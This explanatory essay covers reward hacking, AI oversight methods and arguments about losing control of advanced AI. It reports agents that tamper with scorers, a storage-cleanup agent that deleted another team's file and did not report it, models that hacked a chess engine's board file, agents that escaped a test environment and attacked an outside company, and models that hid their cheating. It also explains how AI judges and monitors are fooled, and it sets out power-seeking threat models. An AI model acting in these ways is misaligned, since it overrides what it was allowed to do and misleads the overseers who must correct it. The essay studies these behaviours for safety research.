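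The curve does not always take this shape, though. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues, who found four possible shapes, depending on conditions: the true reward can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

A more accurate reward model isn't necessarily safer to optimise against. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes reward models that write out their reasoning before giving a score. On a fixed set of test examples, they consistently beat reward models that give only a score. This advantage shrinks, and often reverses, once a policy trains against them. A fixed set contains few of the strange outputs that the policy finds during training.

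The 2022 study didn't find a clear rule for how the amount of human feedback affects the curve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. They prove that if the true rewards of possible answers follow a bell curve, then the gain over the starting model satisfies

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of the true rewards, $K$ is the divergence that training may use, $M$ is the number of comparisons in the data, and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. Whichever of the two quantities in the brackets is smaller sets the ceiling. More optimisation therefore can't make up for too little feedback, and more feedback helps only slowly. With $p = 1$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the second quantity from about 7.1 to 13.3, and the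 ceiling by only 37%. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter model in the role of the human raters, the best achievable gain grew at close to the predicted rate.

The researchers also conclude from this that developers should let $K$ grow in line with $\log(pM)$, because a smaller budget wastes the feedback and a larger one risks over-optimisation.

### Cheating by current models

On real tasks, the gap between proxy and purpose often leads to reward hacking, as with the simulated cars that drove around the end of a stop line. Dharna and colleagues collected 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems, many from the researchers who saw it. In one, a system playing a video game sought out drug-induced hallucinations inside the game, which made it look as if it had succeeded. In another, a system trained on a physical manipulation task found a way around human oversight. They also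 mention language models that manipulated a labelling system to make their performance look better. The collection can't show how common such behaviour is, because Dharna and colleagues were looking for surprises.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a small controlled experiment that trained a model to answer legal questions by rewarding surface features of legal writing instead of correct answers. The model's answers became longer, with more citations and jargon, but they stopped committing to a conclusion, and accuracy fell. The paper proves that never committing is the best policy under any reward of this kind that doesn't penalise it.

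In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published a broader comparison, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. It gives the share of runs in which an AI agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. The company keeps the scenarios private so that developers can't train on them. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that they cover 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in file storage shared by several teams deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

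| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The margins of error are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5), so the order of the top few models means little, but the gap between 4% and 63% is far too large to be chance. Gray Swan sells private tests to AI developers, so it may have a conflict of interest, though Faisal reports that it pays for the public tests itself.

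### Do more capable models cheat less?

In the tracker's data, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which are among the most capable public models, cheated in few runs. Claude Opus 5 cheated more than three times as often as the newer Claude Opus 5.5. These results are evidence against the simplest argument from Goodhart's law, which is that a more capable system will cheat more because it is better at finding loopholes.

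The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found no simple trend either. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, tested whether models would follow stated rules while hacking into a simulated system to find a hidden string of characters. Every model broke the rules in some of its attempts, at rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to a Chinese news report (茄子, 2026, *最新安全评估报告*). AISI concluded that a model's training affects how often it cheats, and that capability alone doesn't explain the rate.

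An experiment by Palisade Research, an AI safety group, points the other way. The researchers told language models to beat the chess engine Stockfish, which the models couldn't do fairly. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 tried to hack the game in 88% of its runs, for instance by editing the file that stored the board, while the earlier o1-preview tried to hack it in 36%. The test is extreme, since a model that doesn't cheat is certain to fail.

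These results are consistent with the over-optimisation curve, which describes one model training harder against one fixed proxy. Two models released a year apart usually differ in their tests, reward models and safety training as well as their ability. A lower rate of cheating may mean the developer improved the proxy faster than its models got better at exploiting it. To separate the two effects, a developer could train models of different ability against the same flawed reward and have people check the results for exploited loopholes.

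The rate also doesn't measure how much damage each case does. One of AISI's hacking tasks was impossible because of a setup error. The model wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's own systems, and set off a security alert. It did no damage, but AISI says it could have succeeded if those systems had been less secure. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a security test escaped from their closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents, which should have had no contact with one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to fool the test's scorer. Weaker models might not have had the skill to do these things. An agent that cheats in 1% of runs but can break into other companies' computers may be more dangerous than one that cheats in 60% but can only edit a local file.

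### A limit set in advance

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that developers of general-purpose AI should set a limit on optimisation before it starts to do harm.

They begin with training, which never produces a system that satisfies its objective perfectly, because the model has limited capacity, the data are finite, and the training procedure stops short of the best solution. They then argue that the objective is itself only a proxy, because nobody can write down everything people want. Some gap will therefore always remain between what the developer intended and what the system learned.

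The third step concerns how harder optimisation affects this gap. Mathematical results by El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Majka suggest that the effect depends on how heavy the tails of the true value and the error are. If the true value has the heavier tail, high scores still mostly reflect value, and optimisation remains useful. As the error's tail gets heavier, optimisation becomes useless and then harmful, with the true value falling as the proxy rises. Developers can't measure the error's tail without a formula for the true goal, and if they had one they wouldn't need the proxy. Maier and colleagues conclude that nobody can tell beforehand where optimisation will start to do harm, and that the harmful case is a plausible default for general-purpose systems. They propose stopping training early enough to leave a safety margin, or restricting the model's capacity.

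The first two steps are hard to dispute, but they show only that a gap exists. AlphaZero's training was also imperfect, yet it kept getting better at Go because its objective, winning, was what people wanted from it. The third step treats the worst case as the default without knowing which case applies. Maier and colleagues' reason is that human preferences have many aspects and a proxy can miss any of them. But the theorems cover particular families of distributions and describe what happens as optimisation becomes extreme. They don't show that a given training run will get that far.

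Another problem is that the proposal is motivated by not knowing where the breaking point is, and a developer who doesn't know that can't tell whether the limit they set is too low, too high or right. Suppose a developer decides in advance to stop at $d = 2$, and the true reward follows the best-of-$n$ curve with $a = 1$. If $b$ is 0.25, the true reward peaks exactly there. If $b$ is 0.05, the developer gets a true reward of 1.8 when 5 was possible. If $b$ is 0.5, the true reward peaked at $d = 1$ and has fallen back to zero by $d = 2$.

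Aouad and colleagues' rule, which sets the budget from the amount of feedback, would help here if the raters' choices reflected what people really want and the true rewards followed a bell curve. But if an output can fool the raters, the feedback is wrong in a way that counting comparisons won't reveal. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that trained on human approval and learned only to look as if it were grasping a ball.

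There is less evidence for restricting a model's capacity than for stopping optimisation early. In the 2022 experiments, over-optimisation was no worse with the larger language model at a given divergence, and it was milder with larger reward models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found that smaller models relied more on crude features such as length. A small model could be easier to contain for other reasons, but its size wouldn't make its proxy more accurate.

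In ordinary cases, I think it makes more sense to watch an independent measure during training and stop when it starts to fall than to set a limit in advance. Developers can do this for a chatbot because a bad version does limited harm before they withdraw it. The case for a limit set in advance is much stronger when one failure could be irreversible, since the fall that would show where to stop might itself be the disaster. Even then, the limit would have to rest on evidence about the particular system, and would be more a judgement about acceptable risk than a mathematical result.

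### Repairing the proxy as failures appear

Engineers rarely keep a proxy that has visibly failed. When a program in the boat-racing game CoastRunners learned to circle forever collecting points instead of finishing the race, people could see the problem and change the reward. On this view, Goodhart's law is a reason to keep revising objectives, and a proxy only has to be good enough for the system currently being trained on it.

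There is good evidence that revision helps. Gao and colleagues calculate what would happen if developers collected new feedback and trained a new reward model at regular intervals. If they do this $k$ times over the same total distance, the true reward rises by

$$b\,d\log k$$

With $b = 0.25$ and $d = 10$, four rounds would raise the true reward from about 4.2 to 7.7. This assumes that each new reward model is as good as the last one was at the start and that the distances add up. The calculation also leaves the ordinary error in each reward model unchanged.

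Baldo and colleagues, whose story-writing model ended up putting "galactic" in almost everything, also trained a model to act as a counsellor, using a reward model trained on clinical psychologists' judgements. Without added penalties, the share of replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%, and the model's score on an outside counselling test peaked at 3.69, then fell to 3.37. With penalties that another language model wrote during training, the score peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.80. That second model could penalise only the habits it could detect. A single round of retraining the reward model on the bad habits the method had found did not prevent reward hacking.

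Another method is meant to guard against failures that nobody has seen. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains a policy against a set of plausible rewards instead of one, so a trick that exploits a quirk in one reward will do badly under others. This works only if the set includes a reward close enough to what people want. If every reward in the set overrates confident answers, the policy will still learn to sound confident.

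Most repairs depend on someone noticing the failure, and training can make that harder. Suppose a system can cheat in a hundred ways and reviewers can recognise ninety of them. They penalise those ninety, and the cheating they can see falls to zero. The other ten still earn a reward, so further training will reinforce them. The reviewers could not tell from their figures whether the system had stopped cheating or was cheating in ways they cannot recognise.

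AISI's results show that some ways of detecting cheating are unreliable. When researchers asked models about their own cheating, the models didn't consistently admit it, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. The reasoning they wrote while working often didn't mention the cheating either. AISI relied on another language model and human checks to review the records, and it treats the cheating rates it found as a lower bound. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) instead plants loopholes in programming tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. This gives a reliable count for the planted loopholes, but not for others that the designers missed.

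Rejecting a cheat may not stop agents from using it once they are at work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents built on six leading models. When told that work passing the visible tests would count as accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before seeing anyone else's work. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat, 34% of agents cheated. The agents were copying from a shared record, so the result doesn't show that penalties fail in training. But a team that catches a cheat would also have to remove it from the record, or other agents may use it.

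How well repair works therefore depends heavily on the task. A carmaker knows after a collision that something went wrong, and a proof checker rejects a bad step within seconds. But a flawed safety analysis can read just like a sound one, and the people who asked for it may act on it for years without discovering the flaw.

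## Supervising work that people cannot judge

Bad work is harder to notice when a system is better at the task than the people judging it. Researchers use the term scalable oversight for methods meant to let a weaker judge, human or machine, supervise a more capable system.

### When checking is easier than doing

A judge doesn't always need the worker's skill. A hard sudoku may take an hour to solve, but anyone can check a finished grid in a couple of minutes.

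Sometimes the saving is enormous. Suppose a machine multiplies two square tables of numbers, $A$ and $B$, each with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, and reports the answer $C$. Redoing the work by the schoolbook method takes a billion multiplications. A checker can instead pick a column $r$ of random 0s and 1s and test whether

$$A(Br) = Cr$$

which takes about three million. If $C$ is right, the two sides always agree. If even one entry in $C$ is wrong, they differ at least half the time, so a wrong answer has at most about a one-in-a-million chance of passing 20 such tests.

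In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) work out when a person could use small random checks to decide whether to accept a stronger model's claim. In one example, an organiser wants to know whether a conference schedule has any clashes. Each check is easy, such as whether one speaker has two talks at the same time. But if there are 200 requirements and the schedule breaks only one, a random check finds the problem 0.5% of the time, and the organiser would do better to go through all 200. Random checks save work only when any error would make many of the possible checks fail.

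People also make mistakes while checking. An organiser who wrongly sees a clash in 1% of checks has only a 13% chance of approving a perfect schedule after 200 checks. People who make more checks therefore catch more false claims but also reject more true ones, and there may be no number of checks that keeps both errors low enough.

### Proofs that a machine checks

In computer-checked mathematics, a very weak judge supervises a very strong worker. Lean has a small program called the kernel that checks each step of a proof. The kernel needs no mathematical insight, because every step must follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is far too long for anyone to read, but *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one independently written checker got through all of it in about 28 minutes.

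An audit of that proof, *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (2026), separates three questions: whether the theorem follows from the axioms, whether the checking program works, and whether the formal statement matches what people meant. A working checker settles the first question.

The proof checker could have bugs, and a system trained to get proofs accepted might exploit one instead of proving the theorem. Breitner (2026) says in *Riemann con leche* that people found a number of bugs in Lean's kernel and other proof checkers in 2026, because AI models had become very good at finding them. He hasn't seen an agent try to exploit one unless asked to. The main defence is to run several checkers written by different people, since they are unlikely to share a bug.

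No proof checker can determine whether the statement being proved is the right one. Suppose someone asks for a sorting program and a proof that its output is always in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, because an empty list is in order. The proof would be valid, but the person forgot to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

A valid proof can also prove something other than the intended claim. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, examined the 290 results in OpenAI's October release that came with Lean code. For around 38 of them, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper announced a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code was only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI hadn't claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw that the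 code passed could easily have concluded that Lean had checked the proof of the conjecture.

The Riemann hypothesis was an easier case because its formal statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, and experts had vetted it carefully, as the Lean community blog points out. New claims usually have no such statement. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes a hardware-design project in which nobody reviewed any of the mathematical proofs. People only had to check whether each proof had passed and whether its statement was the intended one. This saves a lot of work when the statement takes a few lines, but a full specification for a large piece of software can run to hundreds of pages, and nobody can write one for a good novel.

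### Debate

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) discusses tasks that have no clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically wrong. Its main example is deciding whether a body of research shows that a new AI system is safe. Asking more people wouldn't help much, because they would tend to make the same mistakes.

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a solution in 2018. Two copies of a strong model argue for different answers to a question, or one copy proposes an answer and the other criticises it. They take turns for a fixed number of rounds, then a weaker judge picks a winner, which training rewards. If true claims are easier to defend than false ones, the best way to win is to tell the truth and point out the opponent's errors.

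A judge can sometimes settle a question without being able to answer it. Suppose one debater says that a list of 1,024 numbers adds up to 50,000, and the other disagrees. The judge asks the first debater for the totals of the two halves and confirms that they add up to 50,000. If the overall total is wrong, at least one half's total must be wrong too, and the second debater says which. The debaters then split that half in the same way. After ten rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge looks it up, after doing only ten additions instead of the 1,023 needed to add up the whole list.

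This works because the second debater can always find the half with the error, but she may not be able to do that when the argument is long. Suppose a false argument has 1,000 steps, and neither debater knows which step is wrong. The honest debater may have good reason to think the conclusion is false, but if she challenges a step at random, she has only a 0.1% chance of finding the error. Researchers call this the obfuscated argument problem. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes a set of debate rules with worst-case guarantees, and proves that no rules could do better without further assumptions about the human judgements involved. These guarantees apply to idealised debaters and judges, so experiments are needed to find out whether real judges side with the truth often enough.

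### Splitting up the task

Task decomposition is meant to break a hard judgement into easier ones. To judge a 500-page safety report, for example, a person could ask one AI assistant whether each experiment supports its stated result, another whether the statistics are right, and a third whether the report leaves out known risks. The person checks these answers and combines them into a verdict. In a version called iterated amplification, developers then train a model to give the combined answer directly. The trained model becomes the assistant for the next, harder question, and the process repeats.

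The method assumes that people can judge the parts more reliably than the whole, and that they know how to recombine them. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that either assumption holds for safety research. Someone still has to decide how far the results of an experiment on one model apply to another, and experts disagree about this.

Combining findings is hard when they can all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose ten studies find that a system is safe, and each has a 10% chance of missing a real danger. If the studies are independent, all ten will miss it only once in ten billion cases. If they all rely on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and that is the only way they can go wrong, all ten will miss it 10% of the time. A judge could check each study carefully, find nothing wrong, and still be far too confident that the system is safe.

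In a 2020 experiment, people judged arguments, but each person saw only one step. According to Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, the judges could flag some bad arguments, but their opinions of single steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable. AI assistants have improved a great deal since then and can help people with each step, but they can't help much if the flaw lies in how the steps fit together and each person sees only one.

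### A weak teacher and a strong student

Debate and decomposition are meant to improve the judge. In weak-to-strong training, developers use feedback from a poor judge and rely on the stronger model to learn what the judge meant rather than copy the judge's mistakes.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI by using a small language model in place of the human supervisor. They first trained the small model on a task with correct answers, then had it label new examples, mistakes included. Next they trained a much larger model on those labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the larger model on correct answers, to find out how well it could do. They measured success as the share of the performance gap recovered:

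$$\frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}$$

For example, if the small teacher is right 60% of the time, the large student 75%, and the large model trained on correct answers 90%, the student has recovered half the gap, whereas it would score 0 if it only matched its teacher.

On standard language tasks, a GPT-4-level student with a GPT-2-level teacher typically recovered about half the gap between the teacher's performance and what the student could achieve when trained on correct labels. Adding a training term that encouraged the student to be confident in its own answers raised this to nearly 80%. The student can outperform its teacher because it has already learned much of what it needs in its initial training. If the teacher labels most polite messages "polite", the student can learn that the task is about politeness, which it already understands, even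 if some of the labels are wrong.

The results were much weaker when the student was a reward model for a chatbot. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary training on human feedback would probably work poorly for superhuman models without further advances.

They also warned that their experiment might be too easy. A large model has little practice at imitating a small model's mistakes, but a future system will have read vast amounts of human writing and may be very good at predicting human mistakes. It could therefore learn to copy its supervisors' errors. The student models had also read plenty of human-level work before the experiment, but nobody can prepare a superhuman system with superhuman examples in the same way.

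Later work has clarified the conditions for success. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) examined hundreds of saved versions of language models and found that the effect appears only after enough initial training. Before that, the student can't separate the teacher's meaning from its errors. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) points to evidence that too many weak labels can eventually wipe out the gain, presumably because the student has enough examples to learn the teacher's mistakes too.

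A weak model can supervise a stronger one by commenting on its answers instead of labelling or scoring them. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) reports that this improved the strong model's results on reasoning and alignment tests. The strong model can use a helpful comment even if the weak model couldn't solve the problem. The comments must not mislead, but that is easier to achieve than getting every label or score right.

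### How success depends on the gap

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, which a group at MIT published in April 2025, tries to measure how oversight gets harder as the difference in ability grows. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had language models of different strengths play four games in which one side acts as the overseer and the other tries to get past it. They then compared the results with each model's general ability, using the Elo scale from chess. On that scale, a player who is ahead by $\Delta$ points wins with probability

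$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-\Delta/400}}$$

With a lead of 400 points, this comes to 1/1.1, or about 91%, which is odds of 10 to 1.

An overseer may have better odds than those, because a game can favour the judge. Engels and colleagues also let the overseer work in stages. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model and checks the next. Smaller steps are easier, but all of them have to succeed. If a chain had four steps and each worked 85% of the time, the chain would work only 52% of the time.

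With the best number of steps, oversight by debate had an estimated 51.7% chance of success when the overseen system was 400 points stronger than its overseer. The estimates for the other three games were between 9% and 14%. All these rates fall as the overseen system gets stronger.

The debate figure comes from simple question answering with models that are now old, so it doesn't estimate how often an AI company's oversight would fail today. A more useful result is that, on most of the question sets, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were hardly any better at misleading them. If that held for more capable systems, improving the judge would make debate more reliable. But the experiment assumed that the debaters would oppose each other, and strong systems might cooperate against the judge instead. Even if the figure did apply today, a method that fails about half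 the time would be far too unreliable as the only protection against a dangerous system.

### Debate in practice

Experiments in 2026 make debate look more promising, mainly on tasks where someone knows the right answer. The strongest result comes from Google DeepMind, where Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained a model on contest mathematics with a weaker model as its judge (*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, 2026). They kept the correct answers out of the training and used them only for measurement.

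In the ordinary version, the model wrote a solution and the judge voted on it eight times. The model's reward was the share of favourable votes, so six favourable votes earned 0.75. In the debate version, another copy of the model wrote a critique before the vote and received the remaining share, 0.25 in this example. The researchers also trained a model directly on the correct answers for comparison.

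| Source of the reward | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Weaker judge alone | 72.6% |
| Weaker judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed 45% of the gap between the weaker judge and the correct answers, though this was only about two percentage points. With the judge alone, accuracy peaked and then fell while the reward kept rising, as in the over-optimisation experiments of 2022. With a critic, accuracy stayed close to its peak through much more training. This matters more than the small gain, because on a task without known answers, developers couldn't see when accuracy peaked and stop training there.

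When the researchers weakened the judge further, letting the solver reply to the critique made up for much of the loss. But without a word limit, the critic learned to exploit the judge by writing longer and longer critiques, and it won almost every time, whether or not the solution was right. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will lead to this unless designers restrict the players. They also note that a person and a superhuman system may differ in ways that two models from the same company don't.

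*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) helps explain why earlier experiments had conflicting results. Across five pairs of models tested on programming and logic problems, debate clearly helped in three pairs and made no difference in the other two. It helped only when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked what the critic said. Where debate made no difference, judges checked much less once a critic had spoken and treated its opinion as evidence in itself. A single critique gave nearly all the benefit, so long exchanges may not be worthwhile when a model is only judging answers.

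The judges in these experiments could see the whole problem. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) points out that most good results for debate come from tests that hide the source material from the judge. In those tests, debaters can help just by quoting a passage that the judge hasn't read, so the results don't show that debate can make up for a lack of understanding.

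Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate with human judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They collected 507 judgements on scientific and technical subjects that few participants knew about, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true statement and another argued for a false one. About half the participants started with a mistaken belief about the subject.

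| Procedure | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| One adviser, assigned either side | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, one judge | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, group vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate corrected many false beliefs, while a single adviser did not. But the judges' accuracy of 57.6% is not far above the 50% that guessing would give. If such judges made independent mistakes, a majority vote would need more than a hundred of them to be right 95% of the time. People's confidence helped somewhat in identifying correct judgements, since roughly the most confident quarter of judgements after a debate were right 75% of the time.

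AI judges gained less from debate. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but lowered that of a small open model, Gemma-3-4B, from 72.3% to 47.5%. For most of the other AI judges, the change was small enough to be due to chance. This is a problem for plans that replace human judges, who are too slow, with AI ones.

### Judges who see what they expect

Most of these methods depend on a judge who will change their mind when the evidence contradicts their view. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked people to assess GPT-4's answers after telling them it was usually but not always right. Neither of the two simple aids they tried helped overall. When participants researched the answers online, they became more confident in them, including the wrong ones.

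Recchia and colleagues also re-examined an earlier experiment in which people working with a model had done better than people alone or the model alone. They seem to have done so partly because they answered when they knew the answer and trusted the model when they didn't. That works only while people know things the model doesn't, so the advantage should shrink as models improve.

Giving an AI judge tools to gather its own evidence doesn't remove the bias. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested four such judges on five sets of tasks. A single false note about the work, attributed to an authority, overturned up to 40% of the verdicts the judges had previously got right, even though they had collected evidence that should have settled the matter. Some judges confirmed the right answer and then deferred to the note. Simple fixes reduced the effect but never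 removed it.

Other tests found that AI judges can both accept faulty work and reject correct work. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), an AI judge passed 92.3% of the runs that the benchmark's own scoring had failed, and human reviewers mostly agreed with the benchmark. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) found that reasoning models often excused faulty steps when the final answer was right. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a long and elaborate record of the work made some AI overseers confidently reject correct work. Developers therefore can't fix AI judges just by making them stricter.

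These methods have also had little use outside experiments. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026) says there is no documented case of a leading AI company using such oversight protocols in production. Companies do use AI models to grade and monitor other models, but that is different from giving the judge a procedure meant to make up for its weakness.

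Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing such procedures on questions that only specialists can answer. Non-specialists would use debate or decomposition to judge a strong model's work, and researchers would compare their verdicts with the specialists'. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest using research problems that people have solved since the model's training ended. Both tests would show whether a procedure helps people judge work beyond their own ability, but they need someone to know the right answer. For work that no specialist can judge, researchers would have to wait for the consequences, or assume that a method that lets an amateur supervise an expert would also let an expert supervise a more capable system.

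## Whether superhuman skill leads to loss of control

People who can't judge a system's work may still be able to take away its tools or switch it off. Losing control is worse than supervising badly, because people who have lost control can't correct or stop the system when they want to.

A common argument that superhuman skill would lead to loss of control compares people with chimpanzees. Chimpanzees' fate now depends on people, apparently because people are more intelligent, and people's fate might likewise come to depend on more intelligent machines. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, finds the comparison suggestive but weak. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet they have never controlled what happens to mice. They also did not steer human evolution, whereas people decide how to train their machines and what to connect them to.

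### Five steps from skill to loss of control

Carlsmith, who wrote his report at the foundation Open Philanthropy, replaced the comparison with explicit premises that a reader can accept or reject one at a time. In condensed form, the argument is:

1. A system is superhuman at tasks that bring influence, such as research, strategy, hacking and persuasion.
2. It makes and carries out plans to reach goals over a long time, using an accurate picture of the world.
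3. Some of its goals differ from what people want.
4. Keeping its options open, gaining resources and avoiding shutdown help it reach most goals it could have.
5. People can't stop it.

A system that had reached the fourth step would work against the people trying to control it, which makes this danger different from an ordinary accident. Nuclear contamination, for example, is hard to clean up, but it doesn't work against the people cleaning it up.

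Carlsmith's own version has six premises. The first is that people will be able to build such systems. Others are that there will be strong incentives to build them, and that a system that never seeks power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than one that sometimes does but still looks attractive to use. In 2021 he put the chance of all six coming true by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later at more than 10%. He gave the first premise about 65%, so the 5% figure implies about an 8% chance that the other five are all true if the first is.

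Arguments with many steps lose strength quickly. If each of the five steps above had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the whole argument would have a 33% chance. (People could still lose control in some way the argument doesn't cover.)

### What a chess program lacks

Stockfish is far better at chess than any person and threatens nobody. One reason is that winning at chess brings no influence over anything else. Another is that chess and Go programs can plan only about the board. Carlsmith counts AlphaGo and AlphaZero as planners, since they use a model of their world to choose actions that serve an objective. But their search can't find a way to stop someone unplugging the computer, because no position on the board represents that event.

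Carlsmith calls the missing property strategic awareness. A system has it if the model of the world it uses for planning can predict, about as accurately as a person could, what would happen if it resisted being switched off or gained access to more computers. He doubted that self-driving cars had it, because they combine route planning with short-term predictions about other road users.

Skill therefore threatens human control only if it comes with breadth, long-range goals and access to the world. Language models already have much of the breadth because they learned from text about companies, data centres and off switches. But a model that can discuss off switches doesn't necessarily use that knowledge when it plans.

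A model's access depends on what people connect it to. A model that can only print answers for one person to read has very little, while an agent that can use a company's email, payment system and servers has a lot.

Long-range goals are the least certain of the three. Developers usually score each attempt at a task separately, so the reward doesn't directly favour actions that only help after the attempt ends. An agent trained this way might pursue a goal for ten hours and then have no goal. Such a short-lived goal is much less dangerous than one that lasts for years, though ten hours is enough time to break into a network. People may also give agents work with no natural end, such as running an online shop.

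### Why tools become agents

In the early 2010s Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed a way to get superhuman skill without these additions. Google Maps calculates the best route and displays it, and the driver decides whether to take it. Karnofsky argued that an advanced AI could work the same way, by calculating which action would best achieve some aim and then explaining the result. Such a tool would be much safer than an agent, which makes the same calculation and then carries out the action.

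The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that competition would push people from tools to agents. Suppose a trading decision takes one second of computing and one second of human checking. If $h$ is the human's share of the original time and the computer becomes $s$ times faster, the whole process speeds up by

$$\frac{1}{h + (1-h)/s}$$

With $h = 0.5$, a computer ten times faster speeds up the process by only 1.8 times, and even an infinitely fast one could only double its speed. But as the computer gets faster, its owner gains more speed by removing the human check. At the start, removing it would make trading twice as fast. Once the computer is ten times faster, a decision takes 1.1 seconds, including 1 second for the human, so removing the check makes trading eleven times as fast.

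Keeping a person involved may not even improve the decisions. In "advanced chess", each side is a human working with a program. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By about 2007, according to Branwen, the humans' mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games.

Branwen also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. An agent can choose to only answer questions, as a tool does, so the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool. Being able to act also helps a system learn, because it can choose which data to study, look something up, run an experiment, or spend longer on a hard question.

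Even if the best possible agent would outperform the best possible tool, training may not produce that agent, and buyers may not want it if it is less reliable. Much of a language model's ability comes from predicting text, and developers add the ability to act later. This helps with control because a developer can withdraw a model's tools and permissions without removing what it learned from text.

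Branwen's argument has, however, been a good forecast of what people would build. The leading AI companies now sell agents that work for hours on their own. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that companies build them because users want them. It adds that training a system to be more effective tends to make it more driven, citing cases where models found unexpected ways around obstacles. These cases show that models persisted at tasks people assigned them, but not that they had lasting goals of their own.

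Commercial pressure therefore explains the access and some of the planning. There is much less evidence on whether training also produces goals that outlast the task.

### Why shutdown gets in the way of most goals

Very different goals can require the same intermediate steps. A person who wants to cure a disease and a person who wants to build a golf course both benefit from having money and staying alive. Researchers call this idea "instrumental convergence" when they apply it to AI. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, gave the extreme example of a machine that turns the whole planet into computers to maximise its chance of proving a mathematical conjecture, usually said to be the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge's proof with Claude required no such takeover, presumably because Claude was helping under an expert's guidance and wasn't trying to maximise the chance of a proof regardless of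 the consequences.

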